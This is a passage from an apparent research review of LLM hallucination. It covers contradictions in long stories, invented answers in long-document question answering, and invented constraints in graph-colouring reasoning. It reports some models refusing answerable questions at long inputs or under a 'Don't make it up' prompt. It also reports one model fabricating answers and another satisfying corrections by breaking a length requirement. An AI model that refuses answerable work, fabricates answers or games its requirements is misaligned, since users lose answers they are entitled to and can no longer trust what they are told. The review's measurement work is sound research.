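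If the two contradictory passages fell at random, they would lie on average one third and two thirds of the way through the story. If models became less consistent as they wrote, the later passage should come after the two-thirds point, but it comes before or near the middle. A checker that searched the opening more thoroughly than the ending would produce the same pattern, and the planted-error test can't rule this out because its reported results don't give the checker's success by position.

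### Does the density rise with length?

Li, Guo and colleagues report that the number of errors grows roughly linearly with story length. The correlation was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so it doesn't show whether errors per word rise or fall with length.

The published averages indicate that errors per word do not rise with story length, although the total number of errors does. CED counts a model's short and long stories equally, whereas dividing all its errors by all its words gives long stories more weight. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the second calculation gives 0.41 instead of 0.52. It gives a lower figure for 19 of the 21 systems, and for the other two the difference is within rounding. The second figure can be lower only if a model's longer stories tended to have lower error densities.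 The comparison is imperfect because every prompt asked for at least 8,000 words, and whatever made a model stop early may also have affected its consistency.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, controlled the length. They took 20 of the benchmark's prompts, required at least 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 words, and used the same judge. The error counts below follow from the published densities and lengths:

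| Model | CED at 3,000 words | CED at 12,000 | Errors in 20 stories at 3,000 | Errors at 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 1.39 | 0.41 | 9 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 | 0.66 | 10 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 0.25 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.47 | 0.37 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.32 | 0.12 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 | 8 |
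| GPT-5.4 nano | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 2 |

All nine models made more errors in the longer stories, but seven made fewer errors per word. The results for individual models are fragile because one error in a 3,000-word story adds about 0.16 to a model's score. Together, the models made 36 errors in the short stories and 68 in the long ones, which contained 3.6 times as much text.

Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that when a longer story stays coherent, dividing by its length can dilute a small number of errors. They also mention the small sample and differences between models and tasks. Dilution describes the lower error density more than it explains it, because the density would not change if errors occurred at a constant rate. It falls only if the added text contains fewer errors per word or the checker misses a larger share of them.

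In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) argue that judges miss more. A judge that read whole stories by an early version of their writing system reported 3.7 contradictions per story at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000. They also point out that the benchmark's released code counts the subtypes with at least one error, so a second change of eye colour does not change the score.

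Their solution was to have the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words. They compared two ways of writing a novel chapter by chapter. In one, the model rewrites a summary of the story after each chapter. In the other, it updates a structured record. These are the contradictions per 10,000 words, without abandoned plot elements, which the judge still counted over the whole story:

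| Model and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 8.49 | 10.21 | 10.25 | 10.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | 6.06 | 7.82 | 8.14 | 6.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 5.79 | 7.78 | 7.43 | 7.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, record | 5.80 | 6.64 | 6.15 | 5.31 |

With a summary, the density of contradictions rises by about a quarter between 10,000 and 100,000 words, and most of the rise comes by 20,000. With a record there is no lasting rise. If every pair of statements carried the same risk of contradiction, the density near the end of the 100,000-word story would be about 19 times that in the 10,000-word story, because a sentence there has on average about 19 times as much text before it. The actual rise is far smaller, presumably because most pairs of statements in a novel are unrelated. Neither method gives the model the full text by default,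 so the results are weak evidence about a model that writes a whole novel in one pass.

The judge in these tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found all 120 contradictions that Wan and Chen planted, including pairs about 100,000 words apart. A weaker judge's detection rate had fallen from 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words to 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000 words. Judges can therefore undercount contradictions in very long stories, but nobody has shown that undercounting explains the fall between 3,000 and 12,000 words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also reported a contradiction of the expected type in 25% of the control passages, although these contained none.

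The choice of judge matters more than length in these experiments. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote stories directly, its density was 0.66 at 12,000 words with o4-mini as judge and 6.2 at about 9,400 words with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge. Both figures count subtypes. The prompts were different samples from the same benchmark and the second judge's instructions were modified, but the gap is ninefold, so densities from different judges are not comparable.

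### Keeping a record of the story

ConWriter is also a writing system that keeps one record of things that should not change, such as the rules of the world, and another of events, relationships and unresolved plot threads. Before each scene, it lists what must already be true, what must change and what must not happen. It then checks the draft against the list and rewrites faulty sentences. It updates the record only if the scene passes.

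At 12,000 words, this system cut the density by about half for Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 0.08 to 0.03 for GPT-5.4 nano. In a test on five prompts, it used between 3 and 13 times as many tokens as direct writing. In 3,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removing the changing record raised the density from 0.13 to 0.75, and removing the checks raised it almost as much, to 0.68. GPT-5 did not reliably finish stories of 6,000 or 12,000 words under this system. After repeated corrections, it sometimes left the errors in place or fixed them by breaking the length requirement.

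Wan and Chen give an example of the kind of error a structured record prevents. In a novel written from a rewritten summary, Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961. The summary later gives her birth year as about 1963, and 25 chapters after her first statement she gives her birth date as 6 February 1963. A record can store the year as a separate entry, but it also preserves wrong entries. In another story, the bishop who ordered an exorcism is called Armitage in the opening chapter and Haldane in a later one. The model entered "Haldane" in the record, and the name Armitage never appeared again. The system could search earlier chapters and correct them, but GPT-5.6 Luna, which wrote that story, almost never searched.

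## Questions over documents of up to 200,000 tokens

When a model answers questions about documents, the input gets longer, rather than the output as in stories and biographies. If a user loads a company's files into the prompt and asks for one tenant's monthly rent, the answer is a single number however many files there are. The answer must come from the documents, and a model breaks this constraint if it answers when they don't contain the answer. In the biography experiments, a few hundred extra words of preceding text made no measurable difference to GPT-4o, but the inputs here are hundreds of times as long.

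### Documents built from a known world

A researcher counting invented answers has to know that the real answer appears in none of several hundred documents. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) avoids the need to read them all by starting from the answers. Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, calls the method RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating).

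A program fills a database with made-up people, companies and properties and the relationships between them. It then uses templates, not a language model, to turn the records into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. All three kinds of document use the same pool of names, so an agent who closes a lease can also appear in a field report and an evaluation. A program scores each answer by comparing it with the database, so the scoring needs neither human labels nor a model judge.

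The questions fall into three groups:

- questions about one document, such as the monthly rent in a particular lease;
- questions that combine documents, such as how many leases a landlord has;
- probes, which have no answer in the documents.

Some probes ask about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents, using an unused name from the pool. Others ask for a detail missing from a document, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The correct answer is "Unknown" or "N/A", and the fabrication rate is the share of probes the model gets wrong. The model must have invented any specific answer about a landlord who doesn't exist, since it can't have read it in the documents or remembered it from training.

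The first RIKER experiment had too few probes at its shortest length, 32,000 tokens (32K). Its rates there are consistent with 11 probes, each asked eight times. The fabrication rate of Qwen3 Next 80B, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), appeared to fall from 40.9% at 32K to 9.6% at 128K, but a later test with many more probes put its 32K rate at about 7%.

### Thirty-five models at three lengths

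That later test, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), covers 35 open-weight models. Each model answered every question eight times at each of four temperature settings, which control how randomly the model chooses the next token. The runs used 172 billion tokens on chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, and the choice of chip made little difference. The published rates are consistent with 126 probes at 32K tokens and 180 at 128K.

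The table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate at any temperature. The averages in the last two rows are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 3.37% | 12.43% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 5.06% | 9.72% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | not tested |
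| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | **10.25%** |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | not tested |
| Average of the 11 models tested at all three lengths | 23.6% | 26.6% | 39.1% |
| The same average without GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 | 26.3% | 29.8% | 34.8% |

Seven of the 35 models stayed below 10% at 32K, and five of 26 did at 128K. None did at 200K, where Qwen3 Next had the lowest rate, 10.25%. But only 11 models were tested at 200K, because the others do not support inputs that long. Those 11 included only two of the seven that stayed below 10% at 32K, and did not include GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rate at both shorter lengths. The 200K results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model with a rate near 1% at 32K could stay below 10% at 200K.

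Comparing the same 11 models at each length avoids this problem. All of them fabricated more at 200K than at 32K, although Qwen3 4B's rate rose by less than a point. Their average rose by 3 points between 32K and 128K and by more than 12 between 128K and 200K, but most of the later increase comes from the two GLM models. Without them, the average rises by 3.5 points and then by 5, so the typical model's fabrication rate rises slowly, while a few models' rates rise sharply.

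Between 32K and 128K tokens, the fabrication rate rose in 19 of the 26 models and fell in seven. The largest falls, of 8 to 19 points, were in Llama 3.1 8B, Granite 4.0 H Small and Llama 3.2 1B, which all did poorly on the test as a whole. The first two also lost about 10 points of overall accuracy. These falls may not mean that the models became better at noticing what is missing, because a model that replies "Unknown" more often to every kind of question will do better on the probes and worse on everything else. That explanation fits GLM 4.7 less well, since it fabricated less at 128K while losing only 3 points of overall accuracy, but the improvement was gone by 200K.

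Small differences in the table mean little. At the same temperature, GLM 4.5 Air's fabrication rate was 3.37% on AMD chips and 5.70% on NVIDIA chips. That gap is larger than the rise from 32K to 128K tokens for either MiniMax M2 or DeepSeek V3.1.

RIKER's longer collections also contain more similar records. In the first experiment, the 32K collection held 110 documents with 10 leases, and the 200K collection held 637 with 60 leases. A model asked about a landlord who doesn't exist has many more real landlords to confuse with him in the larger collection. A rise in fabrication could therefore come from the number of tokens, the number of similar records or both.

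### Finding a fact and declining to invent one

At 32K tokens, GLM 4.5 Air answered 91.47% of the single-document questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.18%, but on the probes GLM 4.5 Air fabricated 3.37% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 49.50%. A test made only of answerable questions would not show this difference.

Roig concludes that finding a fact and declining to invent one are separate abilities, and this pair of models is good evidence for that. The two can also diverge as the input grows. At 200K tokens, GLM 4.6 still found 58% of the facts present but invented answers to 70% of the probes. Model size doesn't explain the differences in fabrication rates either. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had fabrication rates of 40%, 50% and 27%, while all four GLM models stayed below 17%. Roig suspects that training makes the difference, which is plausible,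 but the study did not compare training methods.

Roig tested a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks the most probable token, and three higher settings. One of the higher settings gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and chip. If temperature had no effect, this would happen in about 67 combinations, so the count favours zero, if anything. Roig, however, takes it to mean that a temperature of zero can increase hallucination for most models.

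The stronger argument against a temperature of zero is that some models more often get stuck repeating themselves until they hit the output limit. At 200K tokens, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59% of its responses at a temperature of zero and 0.05% at a temperature of one. For Llama 3.1 8B at 128K tokens, the shares were 14% and 2%.

### Where the facts lie

In RIKER, an answer can be anywhere in the input. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) controlled the answer's position in *Not All Needles Are Found*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They condensed Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine* to different lengths, inserted made-up facts about the characters and asked 30 questions in a single prompt. Ten questions asked for a stated fact, ten required an inference from the facts, and ten tested whether the model would invent something the text did not contain. A model judge graded the answers, and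 its grades matched a human's on 59 of 60 answers.

They first put all the facts in one paragraph and moved it through the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 found the facts almost anywhere in the text. GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the paragraph was halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst in the middle, where it got about half of the inference questions right.

They then scattered ten facts through a text of the maximum length each model accepts, following nine different patterns. Averaged over the patterns, every model was less accurate on stated facts than with a single paragraph at the same length. Accuracy fell from 99% to 81% for Gemini, 89% to 72% for GPT-5 mini and 68% to 34% for Claude, but only from 99% to 98% for DeepSeek. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) reports a similar result in 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources. At a fixed length, models did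 worse when the evidence was more dispersed, and extra length hurt performance mainly when the evidence was dispersed or there was a lot of it. That comparison is observational, so the questions with dispersed evidence may also have been harder in other ways.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili go further and describe a "distributional collapse", in which scattering the facts makes a model fail completely, but their main example does not fit this description. GPT-5 mini found all ten facts when they were spread evenly and when most of them lay near the beginning and end of the text. It found none when they were packed around the centre, which is one of the least scattered patterns.

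They report that the difference between the ends and the centre is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.00001), but their calculation treats ten answers from the same response as independent. In the response where GPT-5 mini found no facts, it also got every inference wrong and invented nothing, which would happen if it answered "not mentioned" to all 30 questions. That could be a single bad run, and repeating the quiz would show whether it was.

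### "Don't make it up"

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili ran every quiz with two prompts. The standard one told the model to give the most logical answer it could infer if the story did not state one. The other added that it should reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was neither stated nor implied, prohibited any assumption, and ended with "Don't make it up." These are the results at each model's maximum length, with the facts in one paragraph:

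| Model | Maximum length (tokens) | Stated facts found, standard prompt | With "Don't make it up" | No invention, standard prompt | With "Don't make it up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89% | **72%** | 73% | **90%** |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68% | 67% | 78% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% | 97% | 84% | 87% |

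The instruction made a large difference to only one of the four models, GPT-5 mini, which invented less but began to refuse questions that the text answered. Its accuracy on inferences fell from 88% to 68%. Over all lengths, its accuracy on stated facts fell by 6 points, so most of the harm came with long inputs.

For GPT-5 mini at full length, the instruction prevents 17 invented answers per 100 unanswerable questions but loses 17 correct answers per 100 answerable ones. If a tenth of users' questions are unanswerable, it loses about nine correct answers for each invented answer it prevents. That might be acceptable for checking drug interactions, but it wouldn't be in most offices.

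A model can also score high for not inventing by refusing every question, as Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out, so the last two columns need to be read alongside the two before them. The second prompt both added the prohibition and let the model answer "Not mentioned", while the standard prompt gave it no way to say that the text had no answer. Offering "Not mentioned" without the prohibition might prevent many of the same inventions with fewer drawbacks, but they did not test this.

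### Length without distraction

Adding documents makes an input longer and also gives the model more to be distracted by. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the two. They took short problems in arithmetic, school mathematics, multiple choice and coding, split each into the evidence and the question, and put filler between them. They used three kinds of filler, each less distracting than the last:

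1. essays by the investor Paul Graham;
2. blank spaces;
3. masked text, which takes up positions in the input but which the model cannot attend to.

In a separate test, two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, had to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them was 24% lower than without the filler. Evidently, a model that can copy a passage on request may still fail to use it properly when solving the problem.

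Removing the distraction only partly reduced the loss of accuracy. With 30,000 blank spaces, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell by 48 points. With masked filler, its accuracy fell from 97% to 47% on that task and from 86% to 67% on school mathematics. Mistral's accuracy fell by 8 to 34 points with masked filler.

In the masked test, the model attends to the same words as in the short version, so distraction cannot explain the loss, but the evidence is farther from the question. To test the effect of distance, Du and colleagues moved the blank spaces in front of the evidence, so that the question came straight after it. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points, but the model could attend to the spaces in this test. Neither test completely isolates the effect of total length. Placing masked filler in front of the evidence would do so, because it would leave both the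 visible text and the distance unchanged.

The three commercial models in the study did better. With 30,000 blank spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on school mathematics. But Claude lost 68 points on multiple choice and only 6 on mathematics, a difference so large that it may come from something specific to the multiple-choice test. Claude's published arithmetic figures are identical to its coding figures, so one row is probably a copying error. The researchers did not run the recitation check on commercial models because these sometimes refused to recite, so they had to assume perfect retrieval for them.

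These scores measure accuracy, and a wrong answer is not necessarily an invention. In the paper's example, a model restates that x1 = 100 and that x2 = x1, then concludes after 25,000 blank spaces that it does not have the value of x2. The model abstained even though it had all the information it needed to answer.

The remedy is to have the model first recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only the recitation and the question. On school mathematics problems accompanied by about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 36% to 67%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a standard long-document test. The method depends on the model finding the right passage, which is the hard part in a collection of similar leases.

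The filler's topic also affects accuracy. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), models given an unanswerable legal question with random passages scored 95%. When the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, scores fell to between 74% and 77%, because the models attempted answers the passages did not support. Nearly all of RIKER's extra documents are likewise on topic but lack the answer. Similar records therefore probably cause some of the rise in fabrication between 32K and 200K tokens, though no experiment has measured how much.

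### Newer models

Roig ran the 35-model test at the end of 2025, on open-weight models only. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested five other models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on a made-up encyclopaedia of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures. Some questions asked for a fact about one of these that was missing from the text. Sonnet 5 and Gemini were given up to 512,000 tokens of text, and the other three up to 128,000. No model invented an answer in any of the 5,760 responses to these questions.

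Refusals rose instead. When a question contained a false statement, such as the wrong width for a star, the correct response was to point out the mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to answer none of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 90% at 128,000. Sonnet 5 refused 15% at 2,000 tokens and 79% at 512,000.

Eliav acknowledges that the models may have avoided fabrication partly because they decline everything. This is not a serious worry up to 64,000 tokens, because the models also answered at least 98% of the ordinary questions correctly, so they could tell whether an answer was present. Even at 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 answered between 67% and 87% of the ordinary questions correctly, depending on how the text was formatted, so it was not refusing indiscriminately. In one format, though, three quarters of its errors were refusals.

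The result does not contradict RIKER's, because the models are different and Eliav asked only about missing details of things that exist. Eliav also used just 20 such questions at each length, repeated in four formats, so the test could have missed a low fabrication rate at any one length.

Results on medical records are less reassuring. *ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions that a patient's history could not answer. With only the last visit in the prompt, the models answered anyway between 1% and 12% of the time. With the full history, they did so between 9% and 30% of the time, and each model did worse than with the last visit alone. But three of the four did far worse still with no history, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered nearly every question. The error rate therefore does not rise steadily with length. A model given one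 visit may more easily recognize that most of the record is missing.

Two other comparisons favour shorter inputs. In *MemoryDocDataSet* (2026), a model abstained correctly on 94% of unanswerable questions with about 4,000 tokens of context and on 84% with 60,000. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026), four models averaged 15% on unanswerable clinical questions with the patient's full history and 34% with passages retrieved by meaning. Retrieval removes irrelevant text as well as shortening the input, so the difference between those two scores can't be attributed to length or distraction alone.

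Accuracy at long inputs also depends heavily on the task. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 tokens and more. Several models did well until the tasks became harder in ways other than length, and then all of them did badly. Search agents fail in a way closer to Eliav's refusals. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), they gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before their context was full. At the same context length, they did this more often when the context held more traces of failed searches, and telling them to keep looking barely helped.

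## Graph colouring: reasoning that adds constraints the problem does not contain

A graph colouring problem fits in a few lines, its prompt lists every constraint, and a program can check the answer. If a model relies on a constraint that is not in the prompt, it has invented that constraint, whereas a wrong answer about 200,000 tokens of leases can have many causes.

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some of them. The task is to give each vertex one of a fixed number of colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, or to say that this is impossible. Suppose there are two colours and four vertices, with edges 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–0, which form a square. Colouring 0 and 2 red, and 1 and 3 blue, solves it. If a model adds the diagonal 0–2 partway through its reasoning, vertices 0, 1 and 2 form a triangle, which needs three colours.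 The model then concludes that the problem has no solution, which is true only of the graph with the added edge.

An invented edge cannot by itself lead to an invalid colouring, because any colouring that satisfies the extra constraint also satisfies the real ones. Overlooking an edge has the opposite effect. The type of wrong answer is therefore a clue to the cause, even when the reasoning is hidden:

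| Wrong answer | Could an invented edge cause it? | Could an overlooked edge cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Impossible", for a colourable graph | yes | no |
| An invalid colouring of a colourable graph | no | yes |
| A colouring of an uncolourable graph | no | yes |

### Eight people at a party

Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, tested six reasoning models: OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta. They ran o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort and Grok 3 Mini at low and high. The main set has 500 four-colour problems on random eight-vertex graphs, with 50 graphs for each number of edges from 14 to 23 (the maximum is 28). Of these graphs, 306 are colourable.

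Each problem came in two wordings. The "Math" wording lists the edges between numbered vertices. The "Friends" wording lists friendships among eight people, from Alice to Heather, who are going to a party in red, green, blue or yellow shirts. None of them wants to wear the same colour as a friend. Each model answered every problem five times in each wording. This gave 2,500 answers per wording, of which 1,530 were on colourable graphs.

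One of the published prompts lists 21 friendships. Bob, Carol and Dave are all friends with each other, so they need three different colours. Fran and Heather are each friends with all three, so both must wear the fourth colour. They can, because they are not friends with each other, and the other three guests can then choose colours without a clash. A model that adds a friendship between Fran and Heather will conclude that the problem is impossible.

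Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 10% of the colourable problems wrong in the Math wording and more than 20% in the Friends wording, while o3-mini at high effort made no errors in the Math wording and two in the Friends wording. The most common error was calling a colourable graph impossible to colour, except for Grok 3 Mini at high effort, which made only five errors in all. This suggests that the models invented edges rather than overlooked them.

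### Searching the traces

To find invented edges, Heyman and Zylberberg wrote programs that scanned the models' text for claims about edges, then checked by hand the claims that appeared false. The programs miss some invented edges, so the counts are approximate minimums. Reasoning traces were available for DeepSeek-R1, Claude and Grok. For Gemini and for o3-mini at high effort, the researchers had to search the explanations given when the models wrongly answered "impossible". The other models and settings didn't explain their answers in enough detail.

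They then checked whether each wrong answer of "impossible" would have been correct if the graph had contained the invented edges. In the Math wording, this was true of 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 wrong "impossible" answers, but 17 of the 143 from Grok 3 Mini at low effort. Gemini had the highest share, 15 of 16, in the Friends wording.

Some of these matches could be coincidence. In the party example, seven pairs of guests are not friends, and making either of two pairs friends (Fran and Heather, or Carol and Ethan) would make the problem impossible. On that graph, an edge invented at random would therefore pass the check 29% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's 85% is far above this. Grok's 12% is weak evidence that invented edges caused even those 17 errors, and the other 126 need another explanation. *Reasoning* (2025) describes one possibility: in 18% of its failures on a different task, DeepSeek-R1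 claimed that two constraints conflicted when both could be satisfied.

Even if the match isn't a coincidence, it doesn't show which came first. A model might decide that a graph is uncolourable and then invent an edge to justify the decision. GPT-4 made a similar mistake when Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, asked it to check proposed colourings. It typically picked two vertices of the same colour and claimed that an edge joined them. GPT-4 was not a reasoning model, so a model can invent edges without a long reasoning trace.

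### A test that needs only the final answers

The models invented some edges more often than others. In the Math wording, the most common invented edge was generally 6–7, followed by 5–6 and 5–7, and in the Friends wording it was the one between George and Heather. The edges missing from the graphs showed no such pattern.

In a third experiment, Heyman and Zylberberg used this preference to test causation without relying on the traces, which may not reflect how a model reached its answer. They generated two new sets of 400 colourable graphs, all with 20 to 23 edges. Every graph in the first set would become uncolourable if at least one particular missing edge were added. In the second set, adding the edge 6–7 would make every graph uncolourable. If invented edges cause wrong answers and models invent 6–7 most often, errors should rise from the original colourable problems to the first new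 set, and again to the second. Errors rose in this order for almost every model and wording. Invented edges had explained few of the original errors by Claude and by Grok 3 Mini at low effort, but they explained many more in the new sets.

The larger number of edges could explain the first rise but not the second, because both new sets have the same number of edges. The labels may not explain all of the second rise, however. Requiring 6–7 to be critical favours graphs with several critical pairs, in which any invented edge is more likely to do harm. Those graphs also tend to have fewer valid colourings, so they might be harder to solve for other reasons. Renumbering the same graphs so that the critical pair became 0–1 would show how much the labels matter.

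The difficulty of finding a colouring is a less likely cause than it once seemed. In *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025), the same researchers had found more errors on graphs that are hard to colour without backtracking, and concluded that reasoning models are weak at exploring possibilities. But those graphs also tended to have more edges. When they compared graphs with the same number of edges, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer errors on those that were harder to colour without backtracking.

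The reason models invent edges is still unknown. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models may confuse what the prompt states with what they have written in the trace, and that high-numbered vertices may be easier to mix up. The example prompts list edges in numerical order, so pairs of high-numbered vertices come last. Shuffling the list would separate the effect of a vertex's number from that of an edge's place in the prompt.

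### Larger problems, longer reasoning

Errors rose with problem size, and their type changed. On the 63 four-vertex problems, no model got more than 2% wrong in either wording, and there were only 18 errors in 5,670 answers across all models and settings. None of the 18 was a wrong answer of "impossible", so invented edges alone cannot explain any of them. At eight vertices, most errors were wrong answers of "impossible".

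Heyman and Zylberberg also gave o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both at high effort, 500 problems with 12 vertices and six colours. Both models had error rates of at most a few percent, but these were far higher than at eight vertices. In the Math wording, Grok made no errors at eight vertices, but at 12 it wrongly answered "impossible" in 24 of 1,250 attempts at colourable graphs. Nine of those answers would have been correct if the edges it invented had been in the graph. The same was true of most wrong "impossible" answers from Grok in the Friends wording and from o3-mini in both wordings. The most often invented edge was again between the last two vertices, now 10 and 11.

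A larger graph makes the prompt longer, but it also requires more deductions and has more missing edges that a model could invent (10 to 19 with 12 vertices, compared with 5 to 14 with 8). These results therefore cannot isolate the effect of length.

Changing the reasoning effort is a cleaner comparison, because the problems stay the same. At low effort, Grok 3 Mini wrongly answered "impossible" 143 times in the Math wording. At high effort it made no errors of any kind on the same 500 problems. Errors by o3-mini also fell steeply as effort increased. Heyman and Zylberberg do not report the length of the traces, and an effort setting may change more than length, but the direction is the opposite of what we would expect if extra reasoning mainly gave a model more chances to go wrong. (Factual questions, where the prompt does not contain the answer, are a separate matter.)

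Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to catch a mistake. In many responses, the model invented an edge but did not wrongly call the graph uncolourable. In some of these, the graph was already uncolourable or stayed colourable with the extra edge. In a considerable number, the model corrected the mistake before answering, although the researchers observed this informally and did not count the cases.

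In their earlier study, Heyman and Zylberberg advised developers not to rely on longer reasoning, which they expected would not fundamentally improve reliability. The later results only partly support this view. High reasoning effort nearly eliminated errors on eight-vertex graphs, but errors returned on 12-vertex graphs.

### Constraint puzzles in 2026

No 2026 study appears to have repeated the search for invented edges on newer models, but several have tested them on similar puzzles. Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, used 39 types of problem, including graph colouring. For each problem, a model had to give a solution or report that none existed, and a solver checked the answer. These are the results for five of the 12 models, with scores on an easier set for comparison:

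| Model | Easier set | Harder set | Harder set, right about whether a solution exists | Harder set, with Python and solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% | 66.9% | 79.0% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 85.0% | 58.1% | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 51.7% | 67.2% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 42.6% | 56.8% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 18.5% | 72.0% | 70.5% |

The fall between the two sets overstates the effect of difficulty alone, because the harder set includes only problems that at least one leading model got wrong.

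Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran without extended reasoning and made the opposite errors to those in the colouring experiment. It recognised only 17 of the 101 unsolvable problems. It said a solution existed for about 220 of the 228 solvable ones, but most of the solutions it gave were invalid. GPT-5.5 gave an invalid solution to about 40 problems and failed to give the right verdict on about 69. Pati and colleagues read the traces and found that some models had searched for a solution, failed to find one and concluded that none existed. A model can wrongly call a problem impossible in this way without inventing a constraint, which may explain some of Grok 3 Mini's errors at low effort.

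More reasoning effort still helps. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds, including sudoku. The model solved 0.33% with no reasoning, 9.3% at medium effort and 27.0% at the highest setting. At that setting, 35% of requests ran for more than an hour and failed to return an answer, so about 41% of the answers it did return were correct. Letting the model make one move at a time and check the board for broken rules helped even more, raising its score from 20.2% to 56.0% on the puzzles it tried both ways. Each score comes from a single run.

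Problem size is a poor guide to difficulty outside graph colouring. The number of moves a solution required explained only 9% of the variation in how often models solved Waugh's puzzles. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) set the difficulty of 15 types of puzzle by how often Gemini 3 Flash solved them, and in seven of the types the hard puzzles were no larger than the easy ones. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 84.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 78.3%.

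The most direct test of length comes from Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026), in *TopoBench*. They gave DeepSeek V3.2 the first 15% or so of a correct solution, altered it in various ways and had the model continue. They used two kinds of puzzle, Bridges, which involves connecting numbered islands, and Undead, which involves placing monsters among mirrors:

| Change to the partial solution | Bridges | Undead |
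|---|---|---|
| Replace it with the start of a wrong solution | −20.8 points | −11.3 points |
| Add one move that breaks a rule | −10.6 points | −11.3 points |
| Add two failed attempts, each followed by backtracking | no measurable effect | no measurable effect |
| Repeat correct moves to add the same amount of text | no measurable effect | no measurable effect |

One broken rule did more harm than lengthening the trace. But the added text was short compared with the model's own reasoning, which averaged tens of thousands of tokens in failed attempts, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of much longer additions.

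Some of the failures came from misreading the puzzle. When Maniparambil and colleagues rewrote the Bridges grids as comma-separated numbers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 95.3%, though the same change lowered its accuracy on Undead. Awkward formatting is a less likely cause of invented edges, because the colouring prompts already list every edge in plain text.

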